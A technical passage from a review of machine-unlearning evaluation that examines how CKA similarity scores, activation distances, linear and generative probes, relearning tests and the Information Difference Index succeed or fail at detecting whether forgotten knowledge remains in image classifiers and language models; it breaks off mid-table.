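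Xiao and colleagues did not compute CKA, but their results suggest how it would behave. CKA weights components by their squared variance, so it depends mainly on the dominant ones, and relearning undoes most of the change in those. An unlearning method that changes only minor components could lower CKA less than one that changes dominant components, yet make the knowledge harder to recover. Ranking methods by how much they lower CKA could therefore favour those whose effects are easiest to reverse.

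### General damage

CKA also falls when unlearning damages parts of the model unrelated to the forget set. In the three-neuron layer described earlier, replacing the sentence-length neuron with noise lowered CKA to 0.01, but a probe could still recover the toxicity of every compound.

Adding noise can also lower CKA without replacing any of the original activity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA when strong noise appears in directions that a layer did not use before. The original activity remains intact, but CKA with the original layer drops to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of directions the original activity occupies and P is the number of inputs. For 16 directions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.13.

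*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), which compares vision and language models, points out that CKA adds up all pairs of inputs, so even a small group of mismatched inputs lowers the whole score. If a layer randomly swapped the activations of 5 percent of the inputs among themselves, only pairs with no swapped input would still match reliably. These make up about 90 percent of all pairs, so CKA would be about 0.90, assuming many more inputs than components. That is lower than the 0.9999 for the three-neuron layer, which lost toxicity completely.

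The results of Xiao and colleagues show that the amount of general damage to a model can be a poor guide to whether knowledge has been lastingly removed. The next table gives their figures for WMDP-Bio. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the text-prediction loss is relative to the original model's, so higher values mean more damage. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget-set texts more gradually than gradient ascent.

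| Method | MMLU accuracy | Text-prediction loss | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 56.1 | 1.528 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 51.9 | 1.419 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 1.300 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 1.001 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 1.001 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 65.1 percent on MMLU and 64.0 percent on WMDP-Bio. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged text prediction the most, yet relearning restored the forgotten knowledge to its original level or slightly above. The two methods that barely affected text prediction were the hardest to reverse. Xu and colleagues read a persistently low CKA as a sign of permanent damage, and they may well be right, but the knowledge someone wanted to remove can survive permanent damage to a model's general abilities.

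Computing CKA on ordinary text unrelated to the forget set can help identify general damage. If the score falls as much there as on the forget set, unlearning has changed the layer broadly, and the low score on the forget set is no evidence of targeted removal. If the score falls only on the forget set, the change is specific to those inputs, but it could still be a rearrangement that a linear readout can undo, such as multiplication by an invertible matrix.

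## How unlearning studies have used similarity scores

Unlearning studies that use a similarity score compare the unlearned model either with the original model or with one retrained without the forget set. The first comparison shows how much unlearning changed the activations, and the second shows whether they ended up as they would have if the model had never been trained on that data. Unlearning can change the activations a lot without making them more similar to the retrained model's.

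Studies of large language models can usually compare the unlearned model only with the original, because retraining costs too much. Most comparisons with retrained models therefore use image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain.

### Similarity to the original as a forecast of recovery

Xu and colleagues asked whether CKA could indicate if forgotten knowledge would come back. Their forget set for Yi-6B consisted of scientific abstracts and code. They applied 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates, then briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on the whole forget set. At each stage, they used CKA to compare each layer with the same layer in the original model. The table shows accuracy in percent. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

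| Learning rate | CKA with the original | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Near 1 | 16.8, then 80.8 | 14.4, then 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Near 1 | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Close to 0 in most layers | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |

After unlearning, all three models looked ruined, and accuracy gave little indication of which ones would recover. CKA succeeded here because it clearly separated the third model from the other two, and other test results support that separation. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6 percent to 0. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, fell from 73.1 to 19.6 percent, which is about chance. Relearning brought them back to 39.9 and 70.2 percent. A short round of fine-tuning on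 abstracts and code is unlikely to have taught the model school mathematics, so the ability had probably survived unlearning.

The low CKA score correctly identified a broken model, but it does not show that the forget-set knowledge in particular was gone. At the highest learning rate, the model lost everything, and fine-tuning restored neither the forget set nor the retain set. CKA also fell when Xu and colleagues used retain-set inputs. A network too damaged to relearn anything will also fail to relearn the forget set. The learning rate alone would have predicted the same outcome, since it was six times higher in the one case that did not recover.

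A developer would most want to recognise a model that has permanently lost the forget set and kept everything else. Xu and colleagues did not see such a model in their main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was often enough to restore performance. They came closest with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, accuracy was 37.8 percent on the forget set and 55.9 percent on the retain set. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9 percent.

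That result depends on the fine-tuning data, which did not include the forget set. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues showed how much this matters by fine-tuning a single unlearned model, which had a forget-set accuracy of 0, on different sets of data. The percentages in the first column are relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of fine-tuning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
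|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The same model looks almost fully recoverable or not recoverable at all depending on the cell, but a similarity score between the original and the unlearned model has the same value for all twelve cells. At most, the score can forecast recovery for a fixed amount and type of fine-tuning data, and Xu and colleagues limit their claim to this case.

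They interpret CKA values near 1 as "nearly identical subspaces", meaning that the two layers' activations vary along nearly the same directions. But as the spectral formula shows, two layers can score close to 1 and still differ in most of their directions. The high scores on Yi-6B show that the largest components remained after unlearning, and the relearning results show that much else did too.

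### A distance between averages

Xu and colleagues also introduced a measure called mean PCA distance. For each layer, they take the first two principal components of the original model and calculate how far the average activation has moved along each. The distance for the layer is

√(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two movements. Averaging over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.

Mean PCA distance complements CKA in one respect, because it measures only shifts that are the same for all inputs, which CKA ignores. If every direction in a layer turned into noise but the averages stayed the same, CKA would fall to about 0 and mean PCA distance would be 0. Neither measure is suited to finding a fact in a low-variance direction, because CKA almost ignores such directions and mean PCA distance uses only the first two components.

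Across four random seeds on Yi-6B, the average distance after gradient ascent was 9.6 at the lowest learning rate, 11.5 at the middle one and 133.2 at the highest. After relearning it was 2.1, 1.4 and 104.6. For one model and one method, then, a very large distance predicted failure to recover. The forecast does not carry over well to other models and methods:

| Model and method | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy: unlearned, then relearned |
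|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 1.3 | 20.6, then 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 2.6 | 0.0, then 77.2 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 11.5 | 9.1, then 80.0 |
| Yi-6B, RMU | 40.3 | 2.3, then 45.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 | 48.4, then 77.0 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model whose activations had moved less recovered less. RMU on Yi-6B and gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B produced almost the same distance but very different recoveries. This is partly because the distance depends on the size of the activations. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same relative change produces ten times the distance.

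Distances can mislead even within one model. Xu and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on Yi-6B with TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors. At the highest learning rate, the distance was 12.0, close to the 11.5 in the table. Relearning reduced the distance to 1.4 for the run in the table, but only to 11.0 for the TOFU run.

### When lower similarity counts as better

A high CKA with the original model can be read as a sign that unlearning was superficial. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) also count a lower CKA as a better result when they compare unlearning methods. They removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their own method, EC, trains several layers to mix the activations for forgotten classes with those for retained ones, while keeping the retained classes recognisable. They then measured CKA with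 the original model on the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy on retained classes (%) | CKA with the original | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 100 | – |
| Retrained | 84.5 | 86.2 | – |
| DELETE | 80.1 | 97.2 | 19.2 |
| COLA | 72.6 | 89.3 | 36.5 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 75.8 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| SCRUB | 67.5 | 52.6 | 66.3 |
| EC | 72.6 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
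| SalUn | 39.8 | 9.1 | 59.6 |
| Random labels | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.7 |

The model retrained without the 100 classes still had a CKA of 86.2 with the original. EC's CKA was 38.7, which put it much further from the original than the retrained model was. Random labelling had the best value, but it destroyed the classifier.

Lee and colleagues ranked methods by a score that combines CKA with other measures. The score can be reproduced as the harmonic mean of nine terms. Four are accuracies on forgotten and retained classes, with those on forgotten classes subtracted from 100. Three measure how closely the unlearned model's features match the retrained model's in usefulness on other image datasets. The last two are 100 minus CKA and a term based on the Information Difference Index, which estimates how much information about the forgotten classes is left in the layers.

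By this formula the retrained model would score 57.3 and come fifth, behind EC, contrastive unlearning, SCRUB and SalUn, although SalUn gets most of the retained classes wrong and still recognises 23 percent of the forgotten images. This ranking conflicts with the aim of Lee and colleagues, who call the retrained model the gold standard. CKA is the only term that lowers its score this much. If that term instead rewarded closeness to the retrained model's CKA score of 86.2, contrastive unlearning would lead EC by 84.5 to 83.6.

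EC still has good evidence in its favour. It scores 0.05 on the Information Difference Index, where the original model scores 1 and the retrained model 0. Simply aiming for the retrained model's CKA of 86.2 with the original is not enough either, because two models can be equally similar to the original and still be quite different from each other. COLA's CKA with the original is only three points away from the retrained model's, but its index is 0.87.

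Someone removing hazardous knowledge might want a model that differs more from the original than a retrained model would. A CKA score below the retrained model's is then acceptable, but it is not evidence of success, because general damage to the model also lowers the score.

### Comparing with a single retrained model

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed between 100 and 300 classes from ImageNet classifiers of three designs. They compared each unlearned model with both the original and a model retrained without those classes. With ResNet-50 and 100 random classes, the unlearned models' accuracies were close to the retrained model's, but by CKA every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Accuracy and CKA also ranked the unlearning methods differently.

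Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods do not sufficiently erase what the model learned. Their results show that these methods fail to reproduce retraining, but are weaker evidence that class knowledge remains. An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, while a retrained model is trained from scratch. Even if the forget set no longer influenced the unlearned model, that model would probably resemble the original more than the retrained one would.

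To separate these effects, one could train a second model on the full data with a different random seed and compute its CKA with the original. If the two models scored 86 in the ImageNet experiment, the retrained model's score of 86.2 would reflect only the change of seed. If they scored 95, leaving out 100 classes would account for much of the further drop to 86.2.

Kim and colleagues point out that forgetting random classes may also be a lenient test. ImageNet has many similar classes, so a model that has never seen one breed of dog still learns about fur and ears from other breeds. They therefore propose forgetting the classes that most resemble those in another image collection, then testing how well the model's features work on that collection. Here, a successful method should change the features substantially. Lee and colleagues cite the study to support the view that real unlearning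 requires features to diverge from the original, but the features of their own model retrained without 100 random classes diverged only modestly.

### Ten retrained models instead of one

In the most careful comparison so far, *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used seven unlearning methods to remove one of its ten classes. They also trained ten models without that class, each with a different seed, and an eleventh as a control. They averaged each unlearned model's CKA with the ten retrained models, using activations from the last hidden layer. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on images of the forgotten class.

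| Model | Accuracy on other classes (%) | CKA with retrained models, forget set | CKA with retrained models, retain set | Probe accuracy on forgotten class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (control) | 98.7 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1 |
| Original | 98.4 | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2 |
| POUR-D | 96.9 | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 98.4 | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4 |
| SSD | 97.4 | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2 |
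| SCRUB | 99.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.3 | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4 |
| Amnesiac | 97.9 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7 |
| UNSIR | 27.6 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2 |

Every method except Boundary Shrink reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to almost 0. We need the first two rows to judge whether SSD's forget-set CKA of 0.603 is good. Retraining with another seed gives 0.800, and doing nothing gives 0.580. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, covered about a tenth of the gap between these scores. POUR-D, from the paper that recommends CKA for its stability, covered a little under a quarter.

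The other four methods produced models less similar to the retrained models than the original was. These methods cannot have just kept the original's arrangement of the images, because that would have scored about 0.58. UNSIR damaged the network, as its accuracy on the other classes shows. Amnesiac did not, but it rearranged the images of the forgotten class in a way that could not be predicted from either the original or the retrained models.

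The control also shows that a score of 1 is the wrong target. Independently retrained models are less similar on the forgotten class (0.800) than on the retained ones (0.926), presumably because nothing in training determined how they should represent a class missing from the training data. These networks started from weights pretrained on another image collection, CIFAR-100, which may have made them more alike, so the variation might be greater with random starting weights.

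### What a one-class forget set hides

CKA and the probe give different rankings of how close the methods came to retraining. POUR-P has the second-highest forget-set CKA among the unlearned models, but the probe recognises more of the forgotten class in it than in any other. SCRUB trains the model to stay close to the original on retained data and move away from it on the forget set. SCRUB's probe result almost matches the retrained model's, but its CKA is lower than the original model's.

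Centering helps explain this. The forget set contains images of only one class, such as airplanes, and CKA subtracts their average activation. That average includes whatever all airplanes have in common, and so what distinguishes them from ships and birds. The forget-set score therefore compares how two models arrange airplanes relative to one another, while the probe tests whether a model can tell airplanes from everything else. A model can scramble the arrangement of airplanes and still tell them from other classes, as Amnesiac seems to have done.

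Yong and colleagues unintentionally provide an example in their proof that matching outputs do not guarantee matching activations. They take a retrained model and add the same vector to its activations for every forget-set image. The output layer ignores the vector's direction, so the activations change but the outputs do not. As with the shifted forget set described earlier, CKA is exactly 1 on the forget set or the retain set alone, and only a score computed on both sets together could fall.

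Their study also includes a measure that can detect such a shift. For each model, they calculated how the average activation had moved from the original model's, then took the cosine between the movements caused by unlearning and by retraining. On the forget set, the cosines were high, between 0.70 and 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the control. On the retain set, the control scored 0.54, while SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and SSD scored around −0.3, so they moved the average partly in the opposite direction to retraining. SCRUB's movement there was also more than four times as large as retraining's.

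The high cosines on the forget set partly reflect a shared starting point. Both movements start at the original model's average activation, m, so both include the term −m. If unlearning and retraining lead to new averages a and b that have the same length as m but are perpendicular to m and to each other, then (a − m)·(b − m) = ‖m‖² and each movement has length √2·‖m‖. The cosine between the movements is therefore 0.5, even though the cosine between a and b is 0.

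The negative cosines are stronger evidence of failure than the gap between the forget and retain sets, because the control shows nothing like those cosines but has a gap of 0.41, almost the same as POUR-P's. Yong and colleagues also treat the gap as a sign of failure, since methods agree with retraining more on the forget set than on the retain set.

### The split along the retraining direction

To locate the remaining differences, Yong and colleagues computed CKA separately for two parts of the activations. The first part is each image's position along the "retraining direction", the direction in which retraining moves the average forget-set activation. The second part is everything perpendicular to that direction.

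The part along the retraining direction has only one dimension, so its CKA is the squared correlation, across the forget-set images, between the two models' positions along that direction. For pairs of retrained models, this CKA was mostly between 0.65 and 0.79, while the perpendicular part scored between 0.77 and 0.84. In all the unlearned models, the part along the retraining direction scored lower than the perpendicular part.

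This does not yet show that the retraining direction is special, since a single direction may give low scores wherever it points. Yong and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that lead from one retrained model to another. The results differ a good deal between methods:

- For POUR-P and POUR-D, similarity along the retraining direction was below both sets of controls, and similarity in the perpendicular part was above both. The original model showed the same pattern.
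- For Boundary Shrink the effect was clear against the retrained pairs but only moderate against random directions.
- SSD was near the median of the random directions, and SCRUB gave no evidence of a special direction by that comparison.
- UNSIR and Amnesiac had scores below 0.1 in both parts, so their mismatch was spread widely.

Overall, the paper concludes that what remains after unlearning has a structure related to retraining. The evidence is strong for the two POUR variants but mixed or weak for the other five methods. POUR seems to have left much of the original arrangement in place and missed the change that retraining would have made. The split can suggest this kind of explanation, which a single overall score cannot.

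### Reading the reference interval

Yong and colleagues used the ten retrained models to decide when a difference is larger than seed variation. They resampled the models 10,000 times, each time recalculating the range of scores among the retrained pairs and checking whether the tested model fell outside it. They reported a detected inconsistency with retraining if the model fell outside the range in at least 95 percent of the resamples, no signature if it did so in at most 5 percent, and an inconclusive result otherwise.

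The interval for forget-set CKA ran from 0.777 to 0.836, and all seven methods fell outside it in every resample. The result was the same for the other five measures (retain-set CKA, the two cosines and the two parts of the split), except that POUR-P was inconclusive on the two retain-set measures. The control passed on five of the six measures and was inconclusive on the forget-set cosine, where it fell outside the interval in 18 percent of the resamples.

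Yong and colleagues stress that a score inside the interval does not prove forgetting, although a score outside it shows that the model differs from retrained ones on that measure. In their results, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, has a retain-set CKA of 0.916, inside the interval of 0.914 to 0.936. On the forget set, retrained models differ from one another by about 0.2. The loss or survival of one low-variance direction might change CKA by a thousandth, which would be too small to detect against that variation.

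Detecting an inconsistency also does not show what is wrong. SSD and Amnesiac are both judged inconsistent, although one scores slightly above the original and the other far below it.

### Similarity to retraining and speed of relearning

Yong and colleagues then tested whether the differences matter in practice. They fine-tuned the models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) the models needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new images of that class.

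| Model | Forget-set CKA with retrained models | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

POUR-D and SSD relearned the class faster than the retrained models and kept more of their other abilities while doing so. This is good evidence, consistent with the probe, that both had retained something useful about the class. SCRUB was fastest, but this is poor evidence of recovered knowledge because its accuracy on the other classes fell to 0, as it would if the network had started to label every image with the forgotten class.

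Among the unlearned models, however, CKA did not predict the outcome. POUR-D was the most similar to the retrained models, yet it relearned faster than SSD. Amnesiac was the least similar of the four and never reached 90 percent, although a probe could still recognise three quarters of the forgotten class in it. These comparisons are rough, with only three runs per method, but they do not support using distance from the retrained models to measure how much knowledge is left.

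Yong and colleagues found similar results with two larger image collections, a larger ResNet and a small vision transformer. They used only one retrained model in these settings, so seed variation could account for some of the differences, and they present these results as qualitative.

### Which layer to compare

All the CKA values for CIFAR-10 above come from the last hidden layer. Yong and colleagues also compared the models at three earlier points in the network, where the original model and most of the unlearned models scored around 0.9 against a retrained one. The exceptions were Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which had damaged the network more broadly.

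Averaging over all four points would therefore lead to a milder conclusion. If the first three scores are 0.9 for both the original and the control, their four-point averages are 0.82 and 0.875. The gap between doing nothing and retraining shrinks from 0.22 to 0.055, and most unlearning methods would score near that range. A study that reported only an early layer could find almost no difference between unlearned, original and retrained models.

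The choice of layers can also favour a particular method. POUR-P changes only the last hidden layer, so all its earlier layers are identical to the original model's. EC trains several layers to change, and Lee and colleagues average over the network's final blocks, so their score reflects such changes. Neither choice is wrong, but the two studies' scores are not comparable. The layer also matters in language models. On a set of mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found that gradient ascent at high learning rates brought CKA almost to 0 in the last layers. In the vision-language models described earlier, CKA dropped only near the end of the network.

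The effect of the similarity measure depends on the layer. When Yong and colleagues replaced CKA with SVCCA, the control's similarity to another retrained model fell in the last two layers. This made the unlearned models look closer to the standard set by retraining, although the models themselves had not changed. Yong and colleagues therefore prefer CKA, which agrees better across seeds but has low sensitivity to small components.

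### How small samples raise the score

CKA tends to be too high when it is computed from few inputs, because the diagonal of the input-to-input table holds each input's similarity with itself. These values are positive in every model, so two tables agree there even if the models have nothing in common.

We can estimate the effect for two unrelated layers with the same variances along their components. Let T be the total variance, Σλ² the sum of the squared variances, and n the number of inputs. Each of the n diagonal cells averages T in both tables, so together they contribute about nT² to the sum of products. The products of the other cells average 0. When we compare a table with itself, the diagonal contributes nT² again and the remaining cells about n²Σλ². Dividing the two totals gives

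CKA ≈ nT² / (nT² + n²Σλ²) = PR / (PR + n)

where PR is the participation ratio, T²/Σλ², as before. With unlimited inputs the score would be 0. With realistic numbers it can be far from 0:

| Participation ratio | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Forget sets are often small. With 200 questions, one row per question and a participation ratio of 100, two unrelated layers would score about 0.33. Using every token as a row increases n, but tokens from the same text resemble one another, so a thousand tokens contain less information than a thousand separate texts. The CIFAR-10 experiments are much less exposed to this problem because the forgotten class has 5,000 training images.

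In language models with massive activations, one component may account for nearly all the variance. The participation ratio is then close to 1, and the bias from small samples almost disappears. Removing that component to make CKA more sensitive raises the participation ratio and brings the bias back.

A common correction, used in the vision-language study with its 100 inputs, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the remaining sums. This removes most of the bias for unrelated layers, but with small samples the corrected score is still noisy and can even fall below 0. The correction also accounts only for the limited number of inputs, so the result of Xiong and colleagues, which covers the sampling of neurons as well, still applies.

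The bias matters most when a study compares scores from sets of different sizes. Suppose a layer's true CKA with the original is the same on the forget set and the retain set, but the researcher uses 200 inputs from the first and 20,000 from the second. The uncorrected score will tend to be higher on the forget set, so unlearning will seem to have changed the layer less on that data than on the retain set. Using equal numbers of inputs makes the scores easier to compare, but both are still biased.

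## Tests that look for the knowledge itself

Checking whether a model still has knowledge of which compounds are toxic requires a test for that knowledge in particular. Probes and relearning tests can do this, but both produce false positives, which indicate knowledge the model doesn't have, and false negatives, which miss knowledge it still has.

### Linear probes

A linear probe learns to predict each input's label from one layer's activations, while the model's weights stay frozen. The result is the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

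Gao and colleagues probed the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained each probe on images from all classes, including the forgotten ones. The five unlearning methods in the table had reduced the models' own accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 15 percent, and in most cases to almost 0. The table shows the probe's accuracy on those classes in percent, averaged over several choices of forgotten classes.

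| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |

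Compared with the original model, almost every unlearned model seems to have kept most of what it knew. On Tiny-ImageNet, the probe also does far better on the unlearned models than on a model retrained without the forgotten data, which is strong evidence that they kept something. But when the forgotten data is one class of CIFAR-100, the probe does best on the retrained model, so the test provides no evidence of retention for any method.

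The retrained model's score there may be high partly because the probe assigns too many images to the new class. Accuracy on the other classes was 74.1 percent with the probe and 76.0 percent with the model's own output layer. Evaluators should therefore report both accuracies. The contrast with Tiny-ImageNet also suggests that they should test forgetting on whole groups of classes, since a single missing class is easy to recognise from features learned on similar classes.

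A less flexible probe can separate the models better. Gao and colleagues also assigned each image to the class with the nearest average activation, which requires no training beyond computing the averages. On CIFAR-10, this rule correctly classified 47.1 percent of the forgotten class in the retrained model, 80.3 percent after random labelling and 93.7 percent after SalUn. However, less flexible probes are more likely to give false negatives, because they can miss information that a more flexible probe would find.

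The models' own answers were wrong because unlearning had mainly changed the output layer. In a fully trained classifier, the activations for each class cluster around their average, and the output weights for that class point towards it. Gao and colleagues prove that if these averages stay fixed, gradient ascent makes the forgotten class's weights point the opposite way. They then trained only the output layer on random labels. Accuracy fell to 0 on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and stayed at 93.4 percent on the others. No hidden layer had changed, so CKA would be exactly 1 in all of them.

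Their remedy ties the output weights to the class averages during unlearning. Combined with UNSIR, it lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2 percent, far below the retrained model's 77.4 percent. This may suit someone who wants to remove a capability, but it does not match the result of retraining. Combined with random labelling, the remedy left a model that still classified 80.7 percent of the forgotten images correctly without a probe.

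Probes have given similar results in language models. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on random labels to make them forget a skill. Linear probes on the fifth-to-last layer worked about as well after this fine-tuning as before.

### Generative probes

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved that a model's last hidden layer can still contain information that its outputs don't reveal. Because a language model's knowledge rarely comes as a small set of labels, they then trained probes that write out answers.

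The output layer computes a score for every token, V = WR + b, where R is the last hidden layer's activation vector. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the sensitive content S shifts R along a direction v by an average amount μ_S, with random variation of variance τ² around it. Let ε be the most that a step of length 1 along v changes any score, after subtracting a shift common to all of them. Under the theorem's assumptions,

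I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is the next token and C is the text so far. N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With a variance of 1 for μ_S, τ² = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the hidden layer contains at least 3.3 bits of information about the content, while the next token provides at most 0.014 bits.

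The first bound depends on the layers before the output layer, while ε depends only on the output layer. Making the output layer insensitive to v therefore hides the content without removing it. The proof assumes that the random variation is normally distributed and independent of the content and the text so far. It shows that such a model is possible, but not that unlearning methods produce one. For a yes-or-no fact, μ_S takes only two values, so its entropy power is 0 and the first bound guarantees nothing, even though the information may still be present.

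To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained an output layer, or probe, on the activations of each hidden layer. They initialized each probe with the unlearned model's output weights and trained it on 80 percent of the forget set's questions and answers. Each probe then answered the remaining questions, one token at a time.

| Benchmark | Model | Forgotten content | Measure of leakage |
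|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | LLaMA2-7B | 100 news articles and 100 questions | Overlap with the article or answer |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology questions | Another language model's rating from 1 to 4 |

On TOFU, almost all the unlearned models leaked more information from their hidden layers than in their answers. On MUSE-News, the models reproduced almost none of the articles, but probes recovered a good deal of the text from several layers. On the news questions, probes on the final layers scored higher than the models' answers. One model unlearned with NPO gave the year of a party as 2004, but a probe on layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. On WMDP-Bio, models unlearned with three of the methods scored almost 0 at the output, but substantial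 hazardous content was still recoverable from their hidden layers.

The results for RMU show how much the type of probe matters. In earlier work, linear probes that chose among multiple-choice answers detected little knowledge in RMU models. The generative probes detected more knowledge in the RMU model than in the models produced by NPO and a simplified version of NPO, even though the RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three. Choosing between four letters at a single token position is a narrower test than writing out an answer. The result does not show that RMU left the knowledge in a nonlinear form, because the generative probe is also a linear layer.

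The main weakness is that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original but report no probe on a control model that had never seen the forget set. Such a model would be easy to make for TOFU, where fine-tuning teaches the model about the fictitious authors. The probe could also learn a lot from its own training, because the output layer of Llama-3.2-1B has about 260 million weights and TOFU provides 20 questions for each author. If the 80 percent used for training were drawn at random from all questions, the probe trained on about 16 questions per author and could have learned facts that helped it answer the other four. Keeping all questions about some authors out of the probe's training would prevent this.

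Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, an unlearning method that trains a model to make probes of this kind fail. If those same probes fail after training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A probe of a different design or a relearning test would be more informative. On TOFU, PARS had the lowest leakage before relearning (13.0, against 18.6 for NPO), but both methods reached 20.4 afterwards.

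### The Information Difference Index

The Information Difference Index (IDI) builds the comparison with a retrained model into the score. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, label each input 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. They estimate the mutual information between this label Y and the activations Z at each layer ℓ, then compute

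IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^unlearned; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^retrained; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^original; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^retrained; Y)]

The index is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. If the estimates add up to 1.3 bits for the original, 1.1 for the retrained model and 1.2 for the unlearned one, the unlearned model's index is (1.2 − 1.1) / (1.3 − 1.1) = 0.5. Subtracting the retrained model's information removes the information a model can have about a class without training on it. A negative index means the unlearned model's activations contain less information about the forget set than the retrained model's do.

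Mutual information has to be estimated, because the activations have too many dimensions to count outcomes. Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to layer ℓ and retrain the later layers from random weights. This new part, f, turns the activations into a vector. A second component, g, learns one vector for each of the two labels. Training maximises

(1/K) Σₖ log [ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yₖ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yⱼ))) ]

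over batches of K images. The expression is large when each image's vector fits its own label better than the labels of the other images in the batch. Its maximum is a lower bound on the mutual information, so poor training leads to an underestimate and possibly a false negative. Because f contains several layers, the estimate can include nonlinear encodings that a linear probe misses.

As a check, Jeon and colleagues built a method that changes only the output layer of a ResNet-18. It took 6.2 seconds and beat five published methods on a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. Its IDI is exactly 1. They also probed each model by training a new output layer on 2 percent of the CIFAR-10 data, including about 100 images of the forgotten class. The retrained model recognised at most 41 percent of that class, while models unlearned by random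 labelling, SalUn and a third method recognised more than 82 percent. Gao and colleagues trained their probe on the full dataset and got 77.4 percent from their retrained model. The studies may differ in other ways, but limiting the probe's training data seems to make it less able to learn the class from scratch.

Lee and colleagues report both CKA and IDI for models that had unlearned ten classes of CIFAR-100. All the models below correctly classified 74 to 77 percent of the test images from the retained classes, so general damage cannot explain the differences.

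| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes (%) | CKA with the original | IDI (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9 | 100 | 1 |
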